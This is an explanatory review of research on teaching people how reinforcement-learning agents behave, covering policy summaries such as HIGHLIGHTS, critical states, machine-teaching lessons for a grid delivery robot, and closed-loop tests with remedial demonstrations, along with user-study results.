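In two possible states, the delivery robot is on the bottom row of the grid, carrying the package, and its destination is two cells to the right. In the first state, the cell between the robot and the destination has mud. In the second, that cell is clear, but the cell directly above the robot has mud. The table gives the total reward until the robot reaches the destination.

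| Action | Mud ahead | Mud above |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −4 | −7 |
| Right | −5 | −2 |
| Down (into the wall) | −5 | −3 |
| Left | −6 | −4 |
| Pick up (no effect) | −5 | −3 |
| Drop the package | −6 | −4 |
| **Importance: best minus worst** | **2** | **5** |

The second state scores higher because the robot could drive into the mud there. A summary with room for one state would therefore show that state, in which the robot drives straight past a patch of mud. A worker would learn from it only that the robot won't leave its path to drive through mud. The first state shows the robot taking two extra actions to avoid mud, which sets a lower limit on the penalty for mud.

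### From scores to a summary

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent runs in simulation. With the settings from their experiments, it works as follows.

1. Run the agent through 50 simulations and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Keep a list of the five most important states so far. When a new state scores higher than the lowest on the list, replace that one.
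3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive states around each state on the list, ending 10 states after it, so that the viewer can see what led up to the decision and what followed.
4. After adding a clip, wait 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

The five highest scores may all come from similar situations. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important. This requires a measure of the distance between states, but still no model of the viewer.

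### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, five random clips, and the first five clips of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The 200-game and 400-game agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the weakest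 and strongest agents were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

The opening clips misled people about the easiest pair. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and several participants marked it down for that. Someone who judges a robot by its first few minutes could make the same mistake.

A second experiment, with 48 new participants, added the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. Both versions did better than random clips. For the hardest pair of agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the diverse version as with the plain one, but there was no significant difference for the other two pairs. Many participants explained their choice by citing a clip in which the weakest agent was caught by a ghost.

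People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may not realise what it leaves out.

These are solid results for choosing between agents, a decision many users face. But participants had learned the rules of the game, so they already knew what a good player should do. They did not have to infer an objective or predict a move. Amir and Amir list prediction among the measures for future studies.

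### Critical states

A similar rule aims at appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The designer chooses the threshold t. Because the average includes every action, one disastrous option counts for less than in Amir and Amir's score. In the delivery example, the gap is 1.2 with mud ahead and 1.8 with mud above, so the order is the same as under their score but the difference is smaller.

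The second definition uses only the policy. A state is critical if the policy has low entropy there, meaning it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This works for agents trained to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward, since their policies have low entropy only where the choice of action matters. An agent trained in the usual way may have a low-entropy policy everywhere, in which case every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues found the definition based on action values more reliable in practice.

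The user compares the agent's critical states with their own idea of what matters. A passenger might see that a car treats an empty crosswalk as critical and decide not to ride in that car. Another might notice that no critical state shows a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and be ready to take the wheel when a pedestrian does so.

To find out whether people notice such problems, the researchers had 72 people judge programs that play the video game Pong. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, four of which contained an error, and a sixth was told only that the program wins 95% of the time. People trusted the program much less if they saw it make a wrong move (p < 0.0001). Their trust did not fall significantly when the set was missing a critical state or included a state that wasn't critical.

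The missing states are a serious weakness, because an agent that has never learned that red lights matter will not list them. The viewer has to notice that they are missing, and in a game as simple as Pong, most people seem to have assumed that the program could handle the states it left out.

The main study used two neural networks that steer a car on a simulated highway, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once in 700 and once in 640 time steps, but the network with less training failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. For each network, a program took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded states, sorted them into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw these states, random states or a minute of driving, and then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations.

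Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but not significantly so. They were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so seeing critical states may also raise trust in a weak agent. The analysis pooled seven situations, so it does not show whether people intervened in the ones where the worse policy would have failed.

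### What a rule without a learner misses

The importance score depends only on the agent, so a supervisor who has worked with a robot for a year gets the same summary as someone who has never seen it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition within a summary, but it can still show viewers what they already know.

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein make this objection in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Their alternative scores an action by how much more likely it is under the agent's true reward function R\* than under the learner's current beliefs:

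score(s, a) = P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R) over the reward functions R that the learner considers possible

Suppose again that a worker thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be one, three or five actions, that the actual penalty is three, and that the robot always takes the best action. With mud above it, the robot drives straight ahead whatever the penalty, so the score is 1 and the worker learns nothing. With mud ahead, it takes the detour if the penalty is three or five, but not if it is one, so the score is 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. Once the worker has seen the detour and ruled out a penalty of one, that score also falls to 1. The importance scores stay at 5 and 2.

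Choudhury and colleagues report that their method taught a simulated learner the rewards in a small grid more accurately than their baselines did. They have not yet compared it with existing machine teaching methods or tested it on people.

A second gap is that HIGHLIGHTS can choose clips only from states that the agent reached in its simulations. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, describe an agent that always starts in the same room and heads straight for its goal. Clips from its usual runs can't show what it would do in a room it never enters.

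In one study, researchers paused an agent partway through a run, used a second program to move it somewhere unusual, and recorded what it did from there. Online participants saw ten of these clips, ten random clips from ordinary runs, or ten clips of the states where the agent's policy was most decisive. They were then tested on how the agent behaved when it started in a different room, where it performed badly. In one task they picked out its real behaviour from three videos, and in the other they predicted whether it would reach its goal. Participants who had seen the clips from unusual places scored better on one of the two tasks.

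Set Cover Optimal Teaching is less prone to this problem because it considers a demonstration from every possible starting state, which is easy on a small grid but not in traffic.

Amir and Amir point out further limits. With many possible actions, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider, so the gap between the best and worst actions is a poor measure of the state's importance. A badly trained agent has inaccurate action values and may overlook states that people would consider important. The summary also doesn't show how often each situation arises, so viewers may give too much weight to a rare accident.

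### What the rules make easier

The simpler rules need very little information. A program can compute critical states from a policy's outputs or action values, without access to how either is produced. Set cover needs a reward function made of weighted features and an agent that maximises it. The Bayesian teacher in the earlier driving study needs a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and Choudhury and colleagues note that its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

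This makes the rules practical for large neural networks. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents that play Pac-Man from screen pixels and so have no short list of features to teach. They trained one agent on the normal game score, one only to eat power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

The study's 133 participants saw either diverse highlights or clips of typical play, with or without saliency maps. Those who saw highlights were better at identifying the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Among participants who saw no saliency maps, those who saw highlights also chose better between agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference. So people can learn something about an agent's objective from clips chosen without a learner model, although naming an object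 such as a power pill is a much coarser test than predicting how far the agent would go to reach one.

The rules can also expose an agent's mistakes, for example by selecting a highlight in which Pac-Man is caught. A teacher based on inverse reinforcement learning has no good way to present a mistake, because it assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal for some objective.

A method without a learner model still makes assumptions about the viewer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs relies on people who know the task and can generalise correctly from the states they see. This is reasonable for a driver watching a car, but less so for a new worker who doesn't know whether the robot avoids mud.

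### Which approach is better?

None of these studies directly compares the two approaches in tests with people. Lage and colleagues tested summaries for two learner models but none based on importance, though they proposed combining the approaches. Qian and Unhelkar compared their teaching program with importance-based advice, but only on simulated learners.

Two recent studies do not answer this question because neither includes a lesson from a machine teaching algorithm. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as the standard for judging a language model's text summaries. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers teams of agents. Its summaries helped 20 participants answer questions about the agents' coordination better than a baseline summary did, but participants rated them higher only for completeness.

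Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the tests differ. Highlights worked clearly better than random clips when people had to choose the better player. In the earlier driving study, the best lesson did only slightly better than random situations, but participants had to recognise the exact trajectory of a car whose priorities they did not know. A fair comparison would use the same agent and the same number of clips for both kinds of summary, then ask people to choose between agents and to predict actions.

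Research on HIGHLIGHTS found some benefit in showing varied states, and the driving study found some benefit in showing varied manoeuvres. A designer could therefore start with diverse highlights when users need to judge an agent's competence or know when to step in. But the importance score doesn't favour close decisions, which users would need to see to learn how far a robot will go to avoid mud.

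## In what order should the demonstrations come?

A perfect learner draws the same conclusion from a set of demonstrations in any order, because it combines the bounds they supply. But people watch one demonstration at a time, and what they learn from each depends on what they have already understood. Since 2021, Lee and colleagues have tried to design lessons that account for this, with mixed results.

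### Why the smallest lesson may be a poor one

Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) favours close decisions. To learn from one, a viewer must notice the route the robot did not take, count the steps on both routes and work out what the difference implies about mud. A delivery that passes both mud and a charger requires two such comparisons. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested how well people make these comparisons.

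In their first study, 54 people watched a robot in three simple grid tasks: the delivery task, a choice between two goals, and a task in which each step carries a smaller penalty once the robot has picked up a skateboard. One group saw SCOT's two or three demonstrations for each task. The other groups saw the same number of demonstrations, but of medium or low informativeness. Everyone then drew the robot's best route on six new grids per task.

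The group taught by SCOT got 61% of the routes right, against 65% for the medium group and 67% for the low group. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). People also gave lower ratings for informativeness to demonstrations that contained more information by the algorithm's measure (p = 0.04).

In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Lee recalls that the most informative demonstrations overwhelmed people and led to poor results. The ratings support this better than the test scores do. Still, people did not do best with SCOT's demonstrations, as a learner who reasoned like the algorithm would have.

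### What scaffolding means

Teachers often scaffold difficult material. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how an adult helps a small child build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The adult handles what the child cannot yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the rest, and withdraws the help as the child improves. Hendrick writes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the tutor's jobs include simplifying the task and pointing out its important features.

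The evidence for scaffolding is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hendrick describes a 1978 experiment in which children did far better when the tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success. But the experiment had only 32 participants, eight for each of four tutoring styles. In another team's replication with 285 children, published in 2025, adjusting help this way worked no better than the other three styles.

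That replication tested how a tutor should respond to a child's mistakes. For their first lessons, Lee and colleagues used "scaffolding" to mean an order from easy to hard, fixed in advance and not adapted to the learner. The failed replication therefore does not count against their method, but it is a reason to test each form of scaffolding separately.

### From easy to hard

The 2021 method keeps SCOT's demonstrations and puts easier ones before them.

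1. Find SCOT's demonstrations and reserve the end of the lesson for them.
2. Sort all other possible demonstrations by the area of the sphere of weights that each leaves, and group those with similar areas.
3. Take candidates from every other group, so that successive demonstrations differ clearly in how much they convey.
4. From the candidates, choose those that look most like the neighbouring demonstration in the lesson, and among these the one with the least clutter, such as mud nowhere near the robot's path.
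5. Show the demonstrations in order, from the largest remaining area to the smallest.

SCOT's demonstrations come last because they would make the easier ones redundant if shown first. Once a worker has seen the robot drive through mud to avoid a four-action detour, seeing it do the same to avoid an eight-action detour adds nothing. If the eight-action detour comes first, each demonstration lowers the upper limit on the penalty for mud.

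Visual similarity between consecutive demonstrations is meant to reveal why the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot goes round a single patch on one grid but drives through it on the next, and the only difference is a second patch that lengthens the detour, the viewer can see why the robot chose differently.

Lee and colleagues tested the order and appearance of demonstrations together in a study of 108 people, who each saw five per task. Some lessons went from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some contained only highly informative demonstrations. Half of the lessons used simple, similar grids, and the rest used cluttered, dissimilar ones.

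The order made no difference. Participants scored 89% on easy tests and 69% on medium ones whether the lesson went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. However, the comparison may have been weak. The paper describes the hard-to-easy lesson as the reverse of the easy-to-hard one, but also states that every lesson ended with SCOT's demonstrations. If every lesson did end that way, only the first two or three demonstrations changed places.

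On hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did better than those taught from easy to hard (46% against 34%, p = 0.05). Lee and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The first group may have been partly imitating its demonstrations, which resembled the hard tests.

The appearance of the grids mattered more. Simple, similar grids raised scores on hard tests from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001) and had no significant effect on easier tests. But people also found these lessons more puzzling and tiring. They could not replay earlier demonstrations, and some mistook two similar grids for the same one and thought the robot had behaved inconsistently. Lee and colleagues allowed replays in their next study.

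Lee (2024) later reanalyzed these results in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* and found that the skateboard task accounted for most of both effects on hard tests, which limits how far the results apply. In that task, a viewer has to compare whole journeys to see whether fetching the skateboard is worthwhile, whereas in the delivery task the viewer usually only has to look at the cells around the mud.

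### Comparing the robot's route with the expected one

Lee and colleagues concluded that the remaining area was a poor measure of how much a person learns from a demonstration, partly because it doesn't account for what the person already knows. Repeating a demonstration therefore counts for as much as showing it the first time.

The measure also relies on the alternatives used in standard inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot changes one action and then follows its own policy. Few people would think of these. Suppose the robot faces a barrier of mud three patches wide, with the edge of the grid on one side. Going round would add six actions, so it drives through. If it had first moved one cell sideways, its policy would still have taken it through the mud, on a route two actions longer. Comparing that route with the one it took shows only that actions carry a penalty.

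A worker who thinks the robot strongly avoids mud expects it to go all the way round. Compared with that route, the same demonstration shows that mud is no worse than six actions. The expected route is a counterfactual, the behaviour that the learner would have predicted instead of the one shown.

In 2022, Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the one-action alternatives with routes that follow from beliefs the learner might hold. The inequality has the same form as before:

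w · (μ(robot's route) − μ(route expected under belief w′)) ≥ 0

Here w′ is one set of weights the learner might attribute to the robot, and μ again counts the features along a route. The program builds a lesson as follows.

1. Start with all the weights that the learner might consider possible, for example all those in which actions carry a penalty.
2. Draw a sample of beliefs from this region.
3. For every possible demonstration, work out the route that each sampled belief predicts. Wherever it differs from the robot's route, the comparison may give a bound.
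4. Combine the bounds from each demonstration and calculate how much of the region would remain.
5. Show the demonstration with the largest gain, which is the area of the region before the demonstration divided by the area after it.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller region, until no demonstration has a gain above 1.

The two-action detour round a single patch of mud and the drive through a wider barrier show how this produces an order.

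At first, a worker might think that the robot doesn't mind mud, or minds it as much as one extra action. Either way, the worker would expect the robot to drive through the single patch. When the robot goes round it instead, the worker learns that mud is at least as bad as two extra actions.

A worker might still believe that the penalty for mud is 2.5, 6 or 10 actions. With any of these beliefs, the worker would expect the robot to detour around a single patch, so showing another such detour would add nothing. At the wider barrier, a worker who believes the penalty is 6 or 10 expects a four-action detour. The robot instead drives through, and the worker learns that the penalty is at most four actions.

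| Demonstration | Gain if shown first | Gain after the two-action detour |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round one patch, adding 2 actions | 6.8 | 1 |
| Crosses one patch instead of adding 4 actions | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The program would therefore show the detour first and the drive through the mud second. This order makes sense because the detour establishes that the robot avoids mud, and the drive then puts a limit on how far it will go to avoid it.

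Lee and colleagues call the method counterfactual scaffolding. It always picks the demonstration that changes the learner's beliefs most, so despite the name, it starts with the larger gain in this example rather than a small step. It also assumes that the learner draws every available conclusion from one demonstration before seeing the next.

### Introducing the features in stages

The second part of the 2022 method, feature scaffolding, does limit the steps. The program first allows only demonstrations that compare mud with extra actions, then those that compare recharging with extra actions, and finally those that involve all three. A demonstration from the last stage might show the robot crossing mud to reach a charger when a clear route is equally short.

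Each stage needs at least two features, since behaviour reveals only the ratios between the weights. The program counts how often each feature appears in the bounds from all possible demonstrations, and introduces the common ones early because they are useful for comparison. The penalty for an action, for example, is a good reference point because most alternative routes differ in length.

This works for three features but would be impractical for many because, as Lee notes, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Three features have only four combinations of two or more, while ten have 1,013.

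### Which tests are hard?

In 2021, Lee and colleagues rated a test easy if a wide range of weights led to the correct route. Across both studies that year, people got 89% of easy tests right, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

The measure failed when the robot gave up on a task and left the grid. Giving up often supplies only one bound and leaves half the sphere, so the program rated it as easy to predict, but people in pilot tests found it hard. Lee suspects that they tried to work out how the robot would finish the task without considering that it might not. Later studies removed the option to give up.

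The 2022 measure calculates how many of the weights that the learner might currently believe in predict the correct route. The fewer that do, the harder the test.

Suppose the test is to predict whether the robot will cross a patch of mud to avoid a four-action detour. For a beginner who knows only that actions carry a penalty, about 92% of the possible beliefs lead to the correct answer, which is that it will. After the first demonstration, in which the robot goes around a single patch, only 47% of the remaining beliefs do. This demonstration makes the test harder because it rules out the idea that mud is harmless but not the idea that it is very bad. An ideal learner who has also seen the second demonstration would always answer correctly.

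In the 2022 study, scores again fell as the tests got harder, from 86% on easy tests to 71% on medium and 40% on hard ones. People's confidence fell too. But the study did not use the measure's main advantage. The program assumed that every participant knew only which features were good or bad for the robot, so a test had the same difficulty for everyone. The results support the measure but don't show that it is better than the old one, which had separated easy and hard tests about as well.

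### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

For the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and kept the data from 212. The tasks were a delivery task, a revised skateboard task, and one in which two kinds of tile carried different penalties. Coloured shapes stood in for mud, chargers and skateboards so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about them. Participants knew which features mattered but not how much each one mattered.

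Two of the four groups saw demonstrations chosen by expected routes, and the other two saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method. In each pair, only one group saw the features introduced in stages. Every group saw five demonstrations for delivery, five for tiles and seven for the skateboard. Every lesson also left the same final range of weights, so an ideal learner would have gained equally from all four.

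Participants then drew the robot's route on two easy, two medium and two hard grids per task. A route counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward.

| How the program chose demonstrations | Features in stages? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Expected routes | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
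| Expected routes | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Overall, choosing demonstrations by expected routes did not improve scores (p = 0.49). It raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44%, a barely significant gain (p = 0.048), and lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). People also reported more mental effort, replayed demonstrations slightly more often and took longer on the tests.

Feature scaffolding had no detectable effect on overall scores or mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for scaffolding to help.

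The new method's lower scores on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw demonstrations chosen by expected routes without stages. This group scored 75%, significantly below each of the others. With stages, the new method did as well on easy tests as the old one. Introducing features gradually may therefore matter when each demonstration is chosen to challenge the learner, even though it made no difference on average.

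The group taught with the full method, with both parts, scored highest on hard tests and overall, but its lead over the other three groups was not statistically significant. Its median effort rating was also the highest, at 3 out of 5 compared with 2 for every other group.

Lee's reanalysis again traced the result to the skateboard task, where choosing demonstrations by expected routes raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered them on easy tests from 77% to 59%. Neither effect was significant in the other two tasks. So although the delivery robot is a good example for explaining the method, the study gives no clear evidence that the method helps people predict what that robot will do.

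Even the best group got more than half of the hard tests wrong. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes an apparent limit on how well people grasp subtle policies. The fixed lessons in this later study still combine scaffolding with expected routes.

### Did the lesson go too fast?

Lee and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. In their 2024 paper, they explained that the lesson moved on from the early concepts too quickly. Easy tests depend mainly on what the early demonstrations convey, such as that the robot avoids mud at all. The program treats each concept as learned once it has shown it, so a person who missed it gets no second chance to learn it.

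The difference between the groups fits this explanation. Without stages, the program could have covered everything in fewer demonstrations than the other groups saw. To make the lessons equally long in the delivery and skateboard tasks, Lee and colleagues had it choose demonstrations with 70% of the largest possible gain. The lesson may still have been too fast. But stages also reduce the number of features a person must consider at once, so the difficulty could have come from the mixture of features rather than the pace.

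Another explanation, from Lee's thesis, is that people imitated the demonstrations they remembered best. The later demonstrations resembled the hard tests, so recalling them would help there and do little for easy tests. This would explain why the method improved performance on hard tests but worsened it on easy ones, even though anyone who knows the robot's trade-offs precisely enough for the hard tests should find the easy ones simple. But imitation does not readily explain why the loss disappeared when the program introduced features in stages, since those lessons also ended with the subtlest demonstrations.

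A test in the middle of the lesson could help to separate the two explanations. People who never grasped that the robot avoids mud would fail a question about it right after the first demonstrations, while people who understood it but later copied more recent examples would pass at first and fail at the end. All the tests in 2022 came after the lesson, so the program could not detect or correct a misunderstanding.

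## Does testing and correcting the learner help?

A teaching program can test people during the lesson and use their answers to choose the next demonstrations, a method Lee and colleagues call closed-loop teaching. They built such a program in 2024, after their 2022 lessons had improved people's performance on hard tests but worsened it on easy ones.

### Why a fixed lesson loses track of the learner

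A program that plans every demonstration in advance has to predict what the learner will believe at each point. Suppose the first demonstration shows the delivery robot taking two extra actions to avoid a patch of mud, but a worker thinks the robot just prefers the upper path. The second demonstration, planned for a worker who has learned that mud is bad, shows the robot driving through mud to avoid a four-action detour. It is meant to put an upper limit on the penalty for mud, but it suggests to this worker that mud doesn't matter at all, and the rest of the lesson builds on that mistake.

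People also learn at different speeds, so no single pace suits everyone. Lee and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development" for material that is neither too easy nor too hard for a learner at a given moment. In *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons apply it to the gap between the robot's route and the one the person expects. A demonstration with a small gap is easy to understand but conveys little, while one with a large gap conveys more but may make no sense to the person. The program is designed to keep the gap moderate by adding one bound at a time. Because the right level changes as the person learns, the program needs tests to find it.

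Testing may also help people learn. People often remember material better after recalling it than after studying it again, which is called the testing effect. In an example from *Prior episodic learning and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, a student who answers the question "what is the powerhouse of the cell?" is more likely to remember "mitochondria" later than one who rereads the fact, particularly if the teacher then gives the correct answer. According to *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching*, meta-analyses of laboratory research put the average benefit at 0.50 to 0.61 standard deviations.

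The benefit of testing often takes time to appear. *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge* describes an experiment with prose passages. On an immediate test, people who had studied the passages twice did better than people who had studied them once and then recalled them. After two days the recall group did better, and after a week it was far ahead. A test straight after a lesson on a robot's decisions could therefore miss much of the effect. Predicting the robot's route on a new grid takes reasoning as well as memory, so the effect may not be the same size as in memory research.

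### From demonstration to remedial test

The program divides the reward function into short lessons and uses feature scaffolding to introduce the features in stages. Each lesson works as follows.

1. **Demonstrations.** The program shows the robot's behaviour on a few grids, each adding one new bound where possible.
2. **Diagnostic tests.** The person predicts the robot's route on new grids. These look different from the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, which makes copying harder.
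3. **Feedback.** After a wrong answer, the program immediately shows how the person's route differs from the correct one. If every answer is right, the program goes on to the next lesson.
4. **Remedial demonstration.** The program compares the two routes to find the bound that the person missed, and demonstrates it on a simple grid.
5. **Remedial test.** The person applies the same bound on another cluttered grid. After a second wrong answer, the program gives only feedback and further tests until the person answers correctly.

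Suppose a worker has seen both mud demonstrations but still predicts the robot will take a four-action detour round a barrier. The worker seems to think mud is at least as bad as four actions. The program shows the correct route, demonstrates the same choice on a grid with nothing else on it, and tests the worker again. The program derives the missed bound from the mistake, so it need not be one that the lesson set out to teach.

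### Tracking what the learner believes

The 2022 program represented a learner's beliefs as a set of bounds, which cannot handle a wrong answer. After the second mud demonstration, it would record that the worker believes the mud penalty is four actions or less. The worker's four-action detour then implies a penalty of four or more. Only a penalty of exactly four satisfies both bounds, although nothing suggests that the worker believes this.

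Lee and colleagues replaced the bounds with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate reward functions, called particles, and the probability that the learner believes each one.

1. **Start.** The program scatters particles over every reward function that the learner might have in mind.
2. **Reweight after a demonstration.** Particles that fit the robot's route keep their probability. The others lose some of theirs, and lose more the further they are from fitting.
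3. **Reweight after an answer.** The program does the same with the route the person predicted, so a wrong answer favours the beliefs that would have led to it.
4. **Resample.** When a few particles hold most of the probability, the program draws a new collection that favours them, and shifts each one slightly at random so that they don't all coincide.
5. **Reset.** If an answer conflicts with almost every particle, the program scatters new ones among the reward functions that could explain it.

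The reset comes from a problem in robot navigation. If someone picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere, its estimate of its position is wrong, and small corrections will not fix it.

For the reweighting, the program multiplies each particle's probability by a factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

factor = 1 if c · w ≥ 0, and e^(κ c · w) if c · w < 0

Here w is the particle's set of reward weights and c is the difference in feature counts that defines the bound, both scaled to length 1. The number κ sets how strongly each demonstration affects the learner, and Lee set it to 2. Even a particle that contradicts a bound as strongly as possible keeps about 14% of its probability, so later evidence can make it likely again.

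The table applies this formula to a worker who may think the penalty for mud is one, three or five actions. It leaves out recharging and uses only three particles.

| Event | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 (true) | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Robot goes round mud, adding 2 actions | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| Robot crosses mud instead of adding 4 actions | 22% | 41% | 37% |
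| Worker wrongly predicts a detour that adds 4 actions | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Remedial demonstration: robot crosses mud instead of adding 4 actions | 10% | 46% | 44% |

The wrong answer makes a penalty of five the most likely belief, and the remedial demonstration makes three the most likely again. The changes are small because these penalties are close together on the sphere of possible weights. The filter reduces the probability of more distant beliefs more sharply. For example, a belief that the robot gains as much from mud as it loses from five actions would keep only 29% of its probability after the first demonstration, before rescaling.

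The program chooses what to show next by taking 25 widely spaced particles as its sample of beliefs and comparing expected routes as the 2022 program did. This has to happen while the person waits, so Lee calculated the best behaviour for 2,500 reward functions in advance, and the program matches each particle to the nearest of these functions.

The program used the same κ for everyone. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) later used data from Lee and colleagues' participants to estimate how much people learn from a demonstration. It measured this as the share of probability that the updating rule gives to the side of a bound that fits the demonstration, and found about 0.70 for slower learners and 0.81 for faster ones. Lee's κ corresponds to 0.70 by the formula above, so it suits the slower learners but underestimates how much the faster ones learn.

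### Smaller mistakes, mainly on the harder task

Lee and colleagues tested the loop online with 206 people and kept the data from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and the harder skateboard task, in which the agent could also follow a path that lowers the penalty for moving. They then predicted the agent's route on six new grids per task.

The open-loop group saw only demonstrations, which the program had fixed in advance. The partial-loop group also took diagnostic tests and received feedback. The full-loop group also received remedial demonstrations and remedial tests. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard, so the tests replaced some demonstrations.

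| Average regret per test | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the open loop (p = 0.027). The partial loop did not differ significantly from either. Judging by the averages, tests and feedback account for about three-quarters of the improvement, and the remedial steps for the rest. On the delivery task, the remedial steps seem to have added nothing. These are rough estimates because the study was too small to distinguish the partial loop from the other two.

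Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where the full loop had significantly lower regret than the open loop (p = 0.014). In the delivery task, average regret fell from the equivalent of one wasted action per test to about three-quarters of one, where each action has a penalty of 0.21 on the regret scale.

Lee and colleagues first scored each route as right or wrong and found no significant differences. They then chose regret as a finer measure. By that measure, people taught with the full loop made smaller mistakes, but they did not clearly get more routes exactly right. The p-value is also less convincing because regret was chosen after the first measure showed no significant differences.

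The researchers ran the full-loop group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests the other groups should get, so they did not assign people to all three groups at random. During the lesson, the two groups with tests also practised predicting routes, which was the task in the final test. Some of the improvement may come from that practice rather than from a better understanding of the agent. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* reports that meta-analyses disagree on whether practice helps more when it has the same format as the final test.

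The study also doesn't show whether the particle filter was necessary. No group received remedial demonstrations that a designer had prepared in advance for common mistakes, which would be much simpler to provide.

People did not feel that they had learned more from the full loop, as ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. On the skateboard task, people rated the partial loop as less usable than the open loop (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006), and several asked for more demonstrations. Tests that reveal a misunderstanding may be frustrating if learners are then given only the correct answer. The full loop could also be discouraging. One participant wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

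Lee also asked participants to guess the reward weights, but checked only whether the signs were right, such as a minus for mud. In the full-loop group, 40 of 68 people got every sign right for delivery and 37 of 68 for the skateboard. In the open-loop group, 34 of the 66 people whose guesses Lee recorded got every sign right for delivery and 36 for the skateboard. Some may have misunderstood the question, but Lee takes the errors as a further sign that people do not infer weights the way the algorithm does.

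### What is an accurate picture of the learner worth?

Some evidence comes from research on people teaching robots. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study what happens when a teacher's picture of the learner is out of date, which they call teacher-model drift. In their simulations, four teachers take turns showing a learner pairs of examples with the better one marked, and none sees what the others have taught.

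Teachers who always knew the learner's current beliefs needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to bring it close to the right reward weights. Teachers who knew only what they themselves had taught it needed about 1.1. For a reward function with 30 features, that is about 24 rounds compared with 33. When the learner started each teacher's turn by sharing something it had already learned, chosen to correct that teacher's view of its beliefs, the teachers needed about 0.95 rounds per feature. Even teachers with an outdated view of the learner needed fewer rounds than a learner that chose its own questions, which took about 1.6 per feature.

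Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a robot alongside a simulated partner whose lessons they could not see. The robot learned a more accurate reward function when it made corrective statements, but the effect was small.

The result covers only learners who know more than the teacher assumes, which leads the teacher to waste time on repetition. In a fixed lesson about a robot, the usual danger is that the learner knows less than the program assumes, which may be worse than repetition.

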